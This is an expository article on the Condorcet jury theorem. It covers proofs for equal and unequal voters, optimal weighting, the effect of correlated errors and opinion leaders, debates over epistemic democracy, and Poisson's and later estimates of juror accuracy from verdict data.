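# The Condorcet jury theorem and the wisdom of independent judges

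## Condorcet's theorem and its proof, for equal and unequal voters

The Condorcet jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide a question by vote. Suppose the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter picks the correct one with a probability greater than one half. If the voters judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter alone. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises toward certainty. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785. Political theorists have since used it to argue that democracy is good at finding the truth, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated medical tests and other fallible signals combined by counting.

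A voter's competence is the probability that the voter picks the correct answer. Majority accuracy is the probability that more than half of the group picks it. Voters are independent when knowing whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. The classical results all assume independence, but real voters are often not independent because they read the same reports and hear the same witnesses.

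### What Condorcet asked

Condorcet's book, usually called the *Essai*, applies probability theory to decisions that groups reach by voting. It has 495 pages, including a 191-page preliminary discourse written partly for readers who were not mathematicians. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe its problem as how people can be confident that a decision taken by others, such as a jury or an electorate, is correct. The meaning of "correct" is plain enough in a trial. In an election, Condorcet took it to mean the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, and he treated votes as honest but fallible opinions about which one that was.

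Condorcet thought it rational to defer to a collective judgment only when the community is more likely to be right than oneself. He therefore stressed competence, which, according to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, he repeatedly ranked above every other structural factor in voting. In the fourth part of the *Essai*, he considers voters of differing competence, assembly members who influence one another, and votes cast in bad faith. He also discusses the practice of counting relatives' votes as a single vote, which makes sense if relatives tend to make the same mistakes.

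Laplace and Poisson continued the work, and Poisson applied it to the verdicts of criminal juries. Hardly anyone pursued the subject for about a century after Poisson, until Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's result in 1958. The name "Condorcet jury theorem" seems to come from a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

### The theorem for equal voters

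Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the classical premises. Voters choose independently; all have the same competence p; the group decides by simple majority; there are exactly two alternatives, one of them correct; and before anyone votes, each alternative is equally likely to be the correct one. (The theorem itself can do without the even starting odds. They matter when someone wants to interpret an actual count of votes.) Let the number of voters n be odd, so that ties cannot occur. The probability that exactly h voters are right is C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), where C(n, h) is the number of ways of choosing h voters out of n. Majority accuracy is the sum of these terms over every h large enough to be a majority:

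P(n) = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), for h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is between one half and one, P(n) rises with each successive odd n and tends to 1.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. The share of voters who are right has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so it concentrates around p as n grows. A majority errs only if this share falls below one half, which means missing its mean by more than p − 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a deviation by the variance divided by the square of the deviation, which is p(1 − p)/(n(p − 1/2)²). For p = 0.6 the bound is 24/n. This is crude, since with 101 voters it gives 24 per cent when the true error rate is about 2, but it goes to zero as n grows, which is enough to prove the limit. Mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers in 1785, so, as *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020)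 points out, Condorcet's new contribution was the other half of the theorem, the claim that accuracy improves at every step as voters are added.

To see why it improves, add two voters to an odd group. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing members have split by a single vote, and then only if both newcomers side with the minority. Take three voters of competence 0.6. The wrong side leads by two to one with probability 0.288, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so they rescue the decision with probability 0.104. The right side leads by two to one with probability 0.432, and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.16, so they spoil the decision with probability 0.069. The net gain is 0.035. In a group of n = 2m − 1 voters the general expression for the gain is

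C(2m − 1, m) (p(1 − p))^m (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. It also shrinks from one pair to the next. At competence 0.6 the first pair adds 0.048 to the accuracy of a lone voter, the next 0.035, the next 0.028. Further voters bring diminishing returns, then, even when they are perfectly independent.

| Voters | Majority accuracy at competence 0.51 | At competence 0.6 | At competence 0.4 |
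|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 51 | 0.557 | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

Majority accuracy rises much faster with group size when competence is well above one half. At competence 0.8, thirteen voters bring majority accuracy above 0.99. At 0.51, a group of 1,001 reaches only 0.737, as List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy*.

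The column for competence 0.4 mirrors the column for 0.6, because voters who are right with probability 0.4 are wrong with probability 0.6. The same argument, with "right" and "wrong" exchanged, shows that a large group of such voters is almost certain to err. When competence is exactly one half, group size makes no difference. Enlarging a group is therefore risky unless there is some reason to think its members are right more than half the time, which partly explains why Condorcet was so concerned with competence.

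### What a vote margin is worth

Majority accuracy describes a group before it votes. Once the votes are in, the natural thing to ask is how likely the larger side is to be right, given that h voters chose it and k voters chose the other. If the larger side is right, the probability of this particular split is C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^k. If it is wrong, the probability is C(n, h) (1 − p)^h p^k. With even prior odds, Bayes's theorem makes the odds that the majority is right equal to the ratio of the two, and most of the terms cancel:

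odds = (p/(1 − p))^(h − k).

The formula depends on the votes only through the margin h − k, not on the size of the group or the percentage in favour. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces the formula to Condorcet and compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The margins are 12 and 14, so the nearly evenly split jury deserves more trust than the unanimous one. At competence 0.6, the odds that the majority is right are about 130 to 1 for the smaller jury and 292 to 1 for the larger.

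Most people find this hard to believe, with some reason. A thousand independent voters of competence 0.6 should split roughly 600 to 400, so a count of 507 to 493 would be extremely unlikely. Seeing such a count would be a better reason to doubt the figure of 0.6 than to accept odds of 292 to 1 that the majority is right. The rule gives the correct odds only if the assumed competence is correct.

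List adds two qualifications. First, if the prior odds are not even, they multiply the result. If the defendant had one chance in a hundred of being guilty before the trial, a 12 to 0 vote to convict by jurors of competence 0.6 raises the probability of guilt only to about 57 per cent. Second, the rule requires that jurors recognise guilt and innocence equally well. Otherwise, a vote to convict and a vote to acquit no longer cancel exactly, and the size of the jury matters again. List argues that where the classical model holds, a legal rule requiring a special majority should specify a margin rather than a proportion such as two thirds.

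### Unequal voters

Real voters differ in competence, but if they vote independently, the limit depends on their average competence. As the group grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 if the average is above one half and to 0 if it is below. Grofman and colleagues stated this without proof, and Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved it in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. A short argument covers the case in which the average stays above one half by at least some fixed amount d. With n voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is at most 1/(4n) whatever the individual competences, so by Chebyshev's inequality the majority's error rate is at most 1/(4nd²), which goes to zero as n grows. Owen and colleagues gave a longer proof, in which they worked out which distribution of a fixed total competence makes a majority most accurate and which makes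 it least accurate.

In a small group, the majority can be right more often than not when average competence is below one half, and wrong more often than not when it is above. Three voters with competences 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average 0.48. The third is always wrong, so the group is right only when the other two both are, which has probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518. Voters with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but the group is right only when at least one of the weaker two is, which has probability 0.482. In a group of three, an average above 0.529 guarantees that the majority is right more often than not, and the margin needed above one half shrinks as groups grow. If the average is exactly one half, majority accuracy in a very large group can still lie anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. The upper figure occurs when a bare majority of members are almost perfect and the rest are always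 wrong, so that a single error among the good members loses the vote.

An unequal jury can even be more likely to be right than a uniform one with the same average accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of the trade-off between enlarging a jury and training its members, cites a theorem of Hoeffding's to this effect. The theorem requires the average to exceed one half by at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of voters. Voters at 1, 0.28 and 0.28 show why this condition is needed, since their average is only 0.52. An unequal jury must include members who are better than its average, and when the condition is met, their influence outweighs the harm done by the weaker ones. For example, voters at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have a majority accuracy of 0.877, compared with 0.862 for five voters at the average of 0.72.

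When voters differ in competence, enlarging the group does not always make the majority more accurate. If voters of competence 0.6 join a single expert of competence 0.9, majority accuracy falls to 0.792 with two of them and 0.786 with four. Accuracy then rises, but more than thirty must join before the group is as accurate as the expert alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that this initial decline is a general risk of adding much weaker voters, because they can lower average competence enough to outweigh the benefit of a larger group.

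Majority accuracy can also fail to approach certainty when each new voter is less competent than the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can fall to one half if the competence of new members approaches one half fast enough. Suppose the first voter has competence 0.9, the second 0.7, the third 0.633, and the i-th voter's competence exceeds one half by 0.4/i. Although every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, correct votes among the first 10,001 voters outnumber wrong ones by fewer than eight on average, and the difference typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance. Majority accuracy is therefore about 0.53, compared with 0.9 for the first voter alone. When competence declines toward one half in this way, the group approaches certainty only if the total excess of competence over one half grows faster than the square root of the number of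 voters. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for majority accuracy to approach certainty with independent voters of any competence.

Nobody can measure the competence of millions of voters one by one, so it is hard to know whether an actual electorate meets such conditions. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, therefore treats the competences as unknown and puts a probability distribution over them. If that distribution has a mean of one half, the conclusion of the theorem fails with probability one, because voters who are better than chance nearly offset those who are worse, and the remaining difference is no larger than the ordinary noise in the count. If the mean is somewhat above one half, the conclusion holds with probability one. Ignorance about voters is therefore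 no reason for optimism about majorities, and anyone who applies the theorem to a large electorate needs positive evidence that its voters do better than chance on average.

### Weighting the votes

Simple majority gives an expert's vote the same weight as a novice's. A group that knows its members' competences can do better, and Bayes's theorem gives the best rule. Suppose the two answers, A and B, are equally likely before the vote. A vote for A by a voter of competence p multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each voter adds or subtracts log(p/(1 − p)), and A is more likely than B exactly when the total is positive. A majority vote with these weights always picks the answer that the votes make more probable, so no other rule can be right more often.

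Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result for voting in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman developed it further in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). William Pierce's 1961 dissertation on the reliability of digital systems already contained the theorem.

Shapley and Grofman illustrate optimal weighting with five voters whose probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than letting one of the two experts decide alone. Using natural logarithms, the optimal weights are 2.20 for each expert and 0.41 for each of the others. The three weaker voters have a combined weight of 1.22, so they can never overrule two experts who agree. When the experts disagree, their weights cancel and the other three decide. The experts are both right with probability 0.81. They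 disagree with probability 0.18, and the other three are then right with probability 0.648, which adds 0.117. The total is 0.927, so the weaker voters improve on the 0.9 of a single expert when they decide only the cases where the experts disagree.

A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, but its effect on the outcome also depends on the other voters' weights. Among voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest voter's competence rises from 0.55 to 0.65, any two voters outweigh the third, so simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 0.719.

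The logarithm is negative for a voter whose competence is below one half, so the optimal rule counts that voter's vote as a vote for the opposite answer. This is mathematically correct but politically awkward, and Romaniega Sancho replaces these weights with bounded ones that are never less than one. Voters' competences are also hard to find out in practice. Grofman and colleagues report Scott Feld's method of scoring each voter by how often he or she agrees with the majority, much as one might mark a true-or-false exam without the answer key. The method relies on independence, because voters who share a mistake also agree with one another and so will look competent.

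### More than two options

When a decision offers more than two options, it may be unreasonable to expect each voter to be right more than half the time. List and Goodin showed that the theorem does not need this under plurality rule, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They assumed that voters choose independently, with the same probabilities for every voter. If a voter is more likely to choose the correct option than each wrong option, then the correct option is more likely to win than each wrong option, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

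The limit again follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, each option's share of the vote approaches the probability that a voter chooses it, and that probability is largest for the correct option. For a group of fixed size, the proof starts from any result in which a wrong option comes first. Swapping its count with the correct option's gives a more probable result, because the larger count now goes to the option with the larger probability. Since every win for the wrong option can be matched in this way with a more probable win for the correct one, the correct option is more likely to win.

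In one of List and Goodin's examples there are five options, and each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.35 and the others with probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The correct option is the sole winner with probability 0.506 among 11 voters, 0.883 among 51 and 0.974 among 101. This probability rises much more slowly when the correct option has a smaller lead. With three options at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct one is the sole winner among 11 voters with probability 0.268, which is worse than one voter alone because List and Goodin count a tie for first place as a failure. With 1,001 voters the probability is still only 0.489.

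## What happens when voters' errors are correlated

Voters' errors can be correlated even when a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It forbids them to talk to each other and adopts the majority view. The advisers all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most advisers will wrongly predict growth. They may also share a mistaken theory of how credit markets behave. The weather could also affect their judgment by giving them all headaches. If one adviser is wrong, it is more likely that the figures were misleading, and so more likely that another adviser was wrong too.

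Anything that influences several votes at once is a common cause. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if events occur together more often than they would by chance and do not affect one another, they have a common cause, and they become independent once we hold that cause fixed. For example, advisers who all face the same set of figures may well err independently, but across many occasions, some with good figures and some with bad, they will tend to err at the same time.

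### A worked example

Suppose the evidence is sound in 75 per cent of a court's cases and misleading in the rest. Each juror is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. The jurors never confer, and their errors are independent within each kind of case. Their average competence is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Two jurors are both right with probability 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.39, compared with 0.36 if their votes were independent. The difference of 0.03 is the covariance of their votes. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives a correlation of 0.125. The effect on a pair of jurors is small. If one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong rises only from 0.4 to 0.475.

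Let M be the majority accuracy of an independent jury whose members have competence 0.7. In the misleading quarter of cases, competence is 0.3, so majority accuracy is 1 − M. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.75M + 0.25(1 − M), or 0.25 + 0.5M. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and overall accuracy approaches 0.75.

| Jurors | Majority accuracy if independent, competence 0.6 | Majority accuracy with shared evidence, average competence 0.6 |
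|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.668 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.749 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.750 |

Correlated errors reduce a small jury's accuracy only slightly. With 51 jurors the loss is large, and adding more jurors beyond that barely helps. Extra jurors cancel out one another's private mistakes, but not the misleading evidence they all share. Franz Dietrich and Christian List similarly argued in 2004 that voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources cannot be more reliable than those sources, however many voters there are.

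### What unanimity is worth

Correlation also breaks the rule that the odds in favour of the majority depend on its margin. If eleven independent jurors of competence 0.6 all agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the eleventh power, or about 86 to 1, a probability of 0.989. With the shared evidence, the probability that they are unanimously right is about 0.75 × 0.7¹¹ = 0.0148, and the probability that they are unanimously wrong is about 0.25 × 0.7¹¹ = 0.0049. The odds that they are right are then 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Their agreement makes it nearly certain that the evidence points strongly in one direction, but it doesn't help to decide whether that direction is right. Five unanimous jurors already justify a confidence of 0.743, so the next six add less than one percentage point.

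Unanimous error is more than a hundred times as likely here as among independent jurors, and the factor can be far larger. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers, each right with probability 0.7. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. The simulations add correlation by giving each adviser a hidden score that is partly shared. When the correlation between scores is 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and when it is 0.5, they are all wrong about once in 70.

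More agreement can even be a reason for less confidence. Suppose witnesses are normally independent and each is right with probability 0.9, but in 5 per cent of cases a flaw in the procedure makes them all give the same answer, which is right only half the time. Three unanimous witnesses are right with probability 0.965, eleven with 0.93, and thirty with 0.72. Thirty independent witnesses would seldom all agree, even about something true, so unanimity among thirty suggests that the procedure has failed.

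### The effective number of votes

A simple formula measures how much correlation reduces the value of numbers. Score each of n votes 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let each have variance v. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. If the average correlation between two votes is r, the covariances average rv, and the variance of the share of correct votes is

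v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The share of correct votes among m independent voters has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between any two jurors' votes is r = 0.125, 11 jurors are equivalent to about 4.9 independent ones, and 101 jurors to about 7.5. As the jury grows, the equivalent number of independent jurors approaches 1/r, which is 8 in this case, but never exceeds it.

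*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of language models, estimates majority accuracy from this number by treating the count of correct votes as normally distributed. For the court, this gives 0.67 with eleven jurors and 0.72 in the limit of a large jury, but the true values are 0.71 and 0.75. The approximation fails because the share of correct votes in a large jury is close to either 0.7 or 0.3, rather than following a bell curve. A majority errs when the share falls below one half, and the variance alone does not determine how often that happens.

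The table gives four ways in which competence could vary from case to case. In all of them average competence is 0.6, the correlation is 0.125 (to three decimal places) and the effective number of votes approaches eight.

| How competence varies across cases | Majority accuracy of a very large group |
|---|---|
| 0.773 in half of cases, 0.427 in half | 0.5 |
| 0.9 in 25% of cases, 0.5 in 75% | 0.625 |
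| 0.7 in 75% of cases, 0.3 in 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 15.8% of cases, 0.525 in 84.2% | 1 |

In the top row, a large group does worse than one of its members, while in the bottom row it is almost infallible. These groups have the same average competence and the same average correlation, so those two averages alone don't determine how well a group does.

### When large majorities still approach certainty

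If the average covariance between voters is small enough, the majority in a large group still approaches certainty, as Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 (reported in Pivato 2017, *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*). How small depends on what one wants from the group. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the majority in a very large group is at least as accurate as a single voter of competence p if the average correlation r is below ((p − 1/2)/p)². This bound is 0.198 at competence 0.9, but only 0.028 at 0.6. The court's correlation of 0.125 is well over the bound for 0.6. Its large juries still beat a single juror, but the top row of the table shows that another group with the same averages would not.

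Pivato shows that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the population grows if the average covariance between voters tends to zero and each voter's expected vote stays clearly on the correct side. The result also covers plurality voting, averaging and many other rules. Some voters can be strongly correlated as long as most pairs are nearly unrelated. If each of a million voters has a correlation of 0.5 with a hundred friends and zero with everyone else, the average correlation is 0.00005 and the effective number of votes is still about 19,600. Social networks meet the condition if the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population, even when a few people have enormous numbers of contacts. A newspaper that everyone reads violates it, because the newspaper correlates every pair of voters and the average correlation does not shrink as readers join. Negative correlation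 only helps, which Pivato sees as an argument for a free press and adversarial trials.

The best-known model of a common cause is the opinion leader, which Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced in 1989. Each voter copies the leader with probability q and otherwise relies on private judgment. Leader and voters all have competence p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and judging well, which has probability (1 − q)p. A large majority therefore survives the leader's mistakes only if (1 − q)p exceeds one half, or

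q < 1 − 1/(2p).

At competence 0.6, the limit on q is one sixth. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two voters in this model is q². When q is at its limit, the correlation is therefore ((p − 1/2)/p)², which equals the general bound above, so the opinion leader is the worst case that the bound has to cover.

Slightly beyond the threshold, majority accuracy starts to fall only when the electorate is large. If voters of competence 0.6 copy the leader one time in five, the correlation between their votes is only 0.04. Majority accuracy is 0.717 with 11 voters and 0.737 with 101, but it drops to 0.641 with 1,001 and continues toward 0.6, because a very large electorate of this kind merely reproduces the leader's opinion. The correlation here is a third of the court's, but the limiting accuracy is lower.

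According to Pivato, David Estlund's *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) established that leaders can also make majority vote more reliable under certain conditions. A leader can help, for example, by knowing more than the voters. If the leader's competence in the last example rises to 0.8, eleven voters reach an accuracy of 0.807, compared with 0.753 if they all judge for themselves. With 101 voters, the leader's influence lowers accuracy from 0.979 to 0.869, because a group that large has less need of a leader. If voters copy the leader less than one time in six, the group gains some competence and still approaches certainty as it grows.

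### Independence or competence

Votes become independent if we hold fixed the evidence, the shared theories, the heat of the courtroom and every other common cause. But as Dietrich pointed out in 2008, Condorcet's theorem then requires competence above one half in every such case, which nobody should expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. A juror who is right about most trials will be wrong about most of these. If we average over all trials instead, competence above one half becomes plausible, but the votes are no longer independent. The two premises do not contradict each other, but it is very hard to describe a realistic decision in which both hold. In the court, competence is 0.6 over all cases, but the votes are correlated. They are independent within the misleading cases, where competence is 0.3.

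Dietrich and Spiekermann keep independence within each case but weaken the competence premise. They call a case easy if competence in it is above one half and difficult if it is below, and they assume that all voters are equally competent in any given case. They then require only a "tendency to competence", which means that for every positive e, a competence of 1/2 + e is at least as probable as a competence of 1/2 − e. For example, 0.7 must be at least as probable as 0.3. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy never falls as the group grows, provided its size stays odd, and it approaches the probability of an easy case plus half the probability of a case where competence is exactly one half.

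The limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to each kind of case. The steady improvement follows from pairing cases. Adding two voters raises accuracy at competence 0.7 by exactly as much as it lowers accuracy at 0.3. Since the higher-competence cases are at least as common, the total gain is at least as large as the total loss. In the court example, the limit is 0.75 because that is the share of cases with sound evidence.

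High average competence is not enough to satisfy the premise. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, competence is 0.99 in half of cases and 0.49 in the other half, for an average of 0.74. The premise fails because 0.49 is common and 0.51 never occurs. Majority accuracy therefore falls toward one half as voters are added, and is about 0.63 with 1,001 voters. A slight tendency to err that all voters share does much more harm in an electorate than in a committee.

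The structure of the court example also arises outside courts. Suppose an observer cannot tell voters apart, so that a given pattern of right and wrong votes is equally probable whichever voters cast them. If the supply of such voters is unlimited, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that their votes behave as if chance first set one competence for the case, shared by all the voters, and each then voted independently with that competence. Ladha built a jury theorem on this in 1993, and Dietrich and Spiekermann generalised it.

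If each new voter brought new evidence, the majority's chance of being right would again approach certainty as the group grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Even then, something in the patient's physiology might spoil all the tests. Most political questions also come with a fixed body of evidence, which additional voters can examine but not add to.

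### The dispute over democracy

John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for Condorcet's theorem to matter to politics, and Henry Richardson rejects the independence assumption outright. They are right about the assumption. Their objection refutes the idea that a large electorate is nearly infallible, but it doesn't show that having more voters is worthless. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem that doesn't assume independence, and in it larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones.

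Estlund rejects the competence assumption, and Elizabeth Anderson finds both the theorem's assumptions and its conclusions implausible. Even competent people find a very specific truth hard to recognise. Asked whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees, they will usually answer no, and if the true figure is 2.3 they will usually be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this undermines only the assumption that voters are competent in every case, not the assumptions that they are competent on average or tend to be competent. That is fair, but the defence now depends on the whole distribution of competence across cases rather than just the average, and the distribution is harder to observe. Condorcet thought that people who do worse than chance must suffer from some prejudice, and a prejudice shared by many voters is the most damaging kind of common cause of error.

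Christian List, Robert Goodin, Hélène Landemore and Kai Spiekermann nonetheless regard jury theorems as central to the case for democracy. In the court example, fifty-one jurors come within about a tenth of a percentage point of the ceiling, so consulting a million people with the same evidence would add almost no accuracy. A single judge who is right in 80 per cent of cases would be more accurate than either group. Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but he opposes rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those excluded could rightly object. If there is an argument from accuracy for a large electorate, it should rest on the fact that different voters know different things, which makes their errors less correlated.

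### Whether discussion does more harm than good

Discussion exposes citizens to shared influences, which may be a reason for them not to discuss their votes. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld had read Rousseau as wanting each citizen to decide without group debate, and two critics replied in Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Jeremy Waldron argued that independence fails when one person votes a certain way because another does, but that being open to persuasion does not violate it. On this view, one should measure competence after discussion, just before the vote. Estlund likewise attributed the failure to deference rather than communication. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Waldron is right only about independence within a case, because a persuasive speech is a common cause that correlates its listeners' votes across cases.

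Deference measurably lowers a group's accuracy. Grofman and Feld, in their reply, consider nine voters of competence 0.6, whose simple majority is right with probability 0.733. If five of them form a faction and all vote for whatever most of the five favor, accuracy falls to 0.683. If three of those five form a faction in the same way, and two of those three do too, the nine are no more accurate than one of them alone. Splitting the nine into three blocs of three does much less harm and never lowers accuracy by much more than two percentage points.

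Discussion can raise or lower a jury's accuracy. Suppose that discussing the evidence makes the jurors in the court follow it more reliably, so that their competence rises to 0.8 when the evidence is sound and drops to 0.2 when it misleads. The correlation between two jurors more than doubles, from 0.125 to about 0.3, but the accuracy of eleven jurors still rises from 0.711 to 0.744 because their average competence has risen to 0.65. The ceiling on accuracy stays at 0.75. Discussion would raise the ceiling if it exposed some of the misleading evidence, so that jurors were usually right in cases they used to get wrong. It would lower the ceiling if jurors adopted a confident mistake in a case they would otherwise have got right.

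Pivato examines a model in which voters hold numerical opinions and each voter moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. If no one's total influence exceeds a fixed limit, however large the population, the average covariance still approaches zero as the group grows, and a large group still approaches the truth. The model leaves out what people might learn from each other's reasons, so it shows only that discussion need not make an already reliable large group unreliable when each person's influence is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves judgment, but grants that groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow bad leaders.

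## Evidence from juries, crowds and forecasters

In a real trial, usually nobody knows who was guilty, so we can't directly measure how often juries are right. But courts record how many defendants juries convict, and sometimes by how many votes. In the 1830s Poisson saw that, under assumptions close to Condorcet's, these figures are enough to estimate how often jurors err.

### Poisson's inference from verdicts

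From 1825 to 1830 a French jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. About 7,000 people stood trial each year. Juries convicted 61 per cent of them, and 7 per cent of all the accused lost by exactly seven votes to five, according to Poisson, in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835). Suppose a share g of the accused are guilty, and each juror independently votes correctly with probability p, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The probability of exactly h votes to convict is then

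C(12, h) [g p^h (1 − p)^(12 − h) + (1 − g)(1 − p)^h p^(12 − h)].

This must equal 0.07 for h = 7 and sum to 0.61 over h = 7 to 12. Poisson solved these two equations for the two unknowns and got g = 0.64 and p a little under 0.75. The odds that one of the narrowest convictions was correct are then (0.64/0.36) × 3², or 16 to 1, so about 6 per cent of them were mistaken.

The equations have a second solution, g = 0.36 and p = 0.25, which gives exactly the same conviction rates. Poisson knew this, as Solomon (1983) notes in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*. France might have been trying mostly innocent people before jurors who were wrong three times in four. Poisson ruled this out by assuming that jurors do better than chance, which is the premise one would like to test. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) find the same ambiguity in elections. If a large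 electorate of independent, equally competent voters splits 60 to 40, their competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, and we cannot tell which from the count. The US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution by 88 votes to 2. By the same reasoning, senators would be right about 98 per cent of the time on such a question, or about 2 per cent, and both are hard to believe. Goodin and Estlund think it more likely that the senators all relied on President Johnson's fabrications.

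Poisson also defined "guilty" unusually, to mean "convictable", with evidence strong enough that public safety called for a conviction. That was wise, because vote counts cannot be used to tell a guilty defendant from an innocent one who looks guilty to the jurors. Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in a tenth of all trials and each juror follows it, right or wrong, with probability 0.75. Every vote count is exactly as likely as before, but the jurors' true competence is now 0.70, and the share of convicted people who are innocent rises from under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. This method therefore cannot detect misleading cases, which matter most for the value of a large jury.

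### What American first ballots add

Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon applied Poisson's model to American juries in the 1970s. Verdicts usually had to be unanimous, so Gelfand and Solomon needed votes taken before the jurors had reached agreement. The only published source was Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), which gave first ballots for 225 juries of twelve. The best-fitting values were 0.69 for the share of guilty defendants and 0.88 for juror competence.

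With more than two numbers to fit, we can check the model as well as estimate from it. The right-hand column below is calculated from the two fitted values.

| First-ballot votes to acquit | Juries observed | Juries expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 33.5 |
| 1 to 5 | 105 | 121.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 7 to 11 | 41 | 54.6 |
| 12 | 26 | 15.0 |

The model fits the middle row badly. Independent jurors who are each right 88 per cent of the time should split evenly about once in 780 trials, but the juries in this row split evenly about once in 22. Unanimous ballots are also more common than the model predicts. Discussion before the first vote might explain the extra unanimity, but it hardly explains the even splits. Both make sense if competence varies from trial to trial, near one in some and near one half in others, so that jurors tend to make errors in the same cases.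 We can't tell from the ballots whether competence ever drops below one half.

Solomon puts more weight on final verdicts. When one to five jurors favoured acquittal on the first ballot, the jury went on to convict 86 per cent of the time, so a nominally unanimous jury behaves much like a majority vote. With a slightly adjusted table for converting first ballots into verdicts, the model reproduces the national rates of conviction, acquittal and deadlock almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because there are only three rates and they sum to one. The model also implies that smaller juries make more mistakes. With six jurors, 3.3 per cent of the people convicted are innocent and 14 per cent of those acquitted are guilty, compared with 2.2 and 6 per cent with twelve jurors. Correlated errors would probably narrow the gap.

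Researchers can also compare a jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. Of the 3,576 trials Kalven and Zeisel studied, the jury convicted where the judge would have acquitted in 3 per cent, and acquitted where the judge would have convicted in 19 per cent. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the two opinions are not fully independent because the judge and jury heard the same witnesses.

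### Voting against one's own evidence

All of this assumes that jurors vote for what they individually believe. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that rational jurors may not, even when they all want the same correct verdict. A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes leave it undecided, so a careful juror should ask what would be true in that case.

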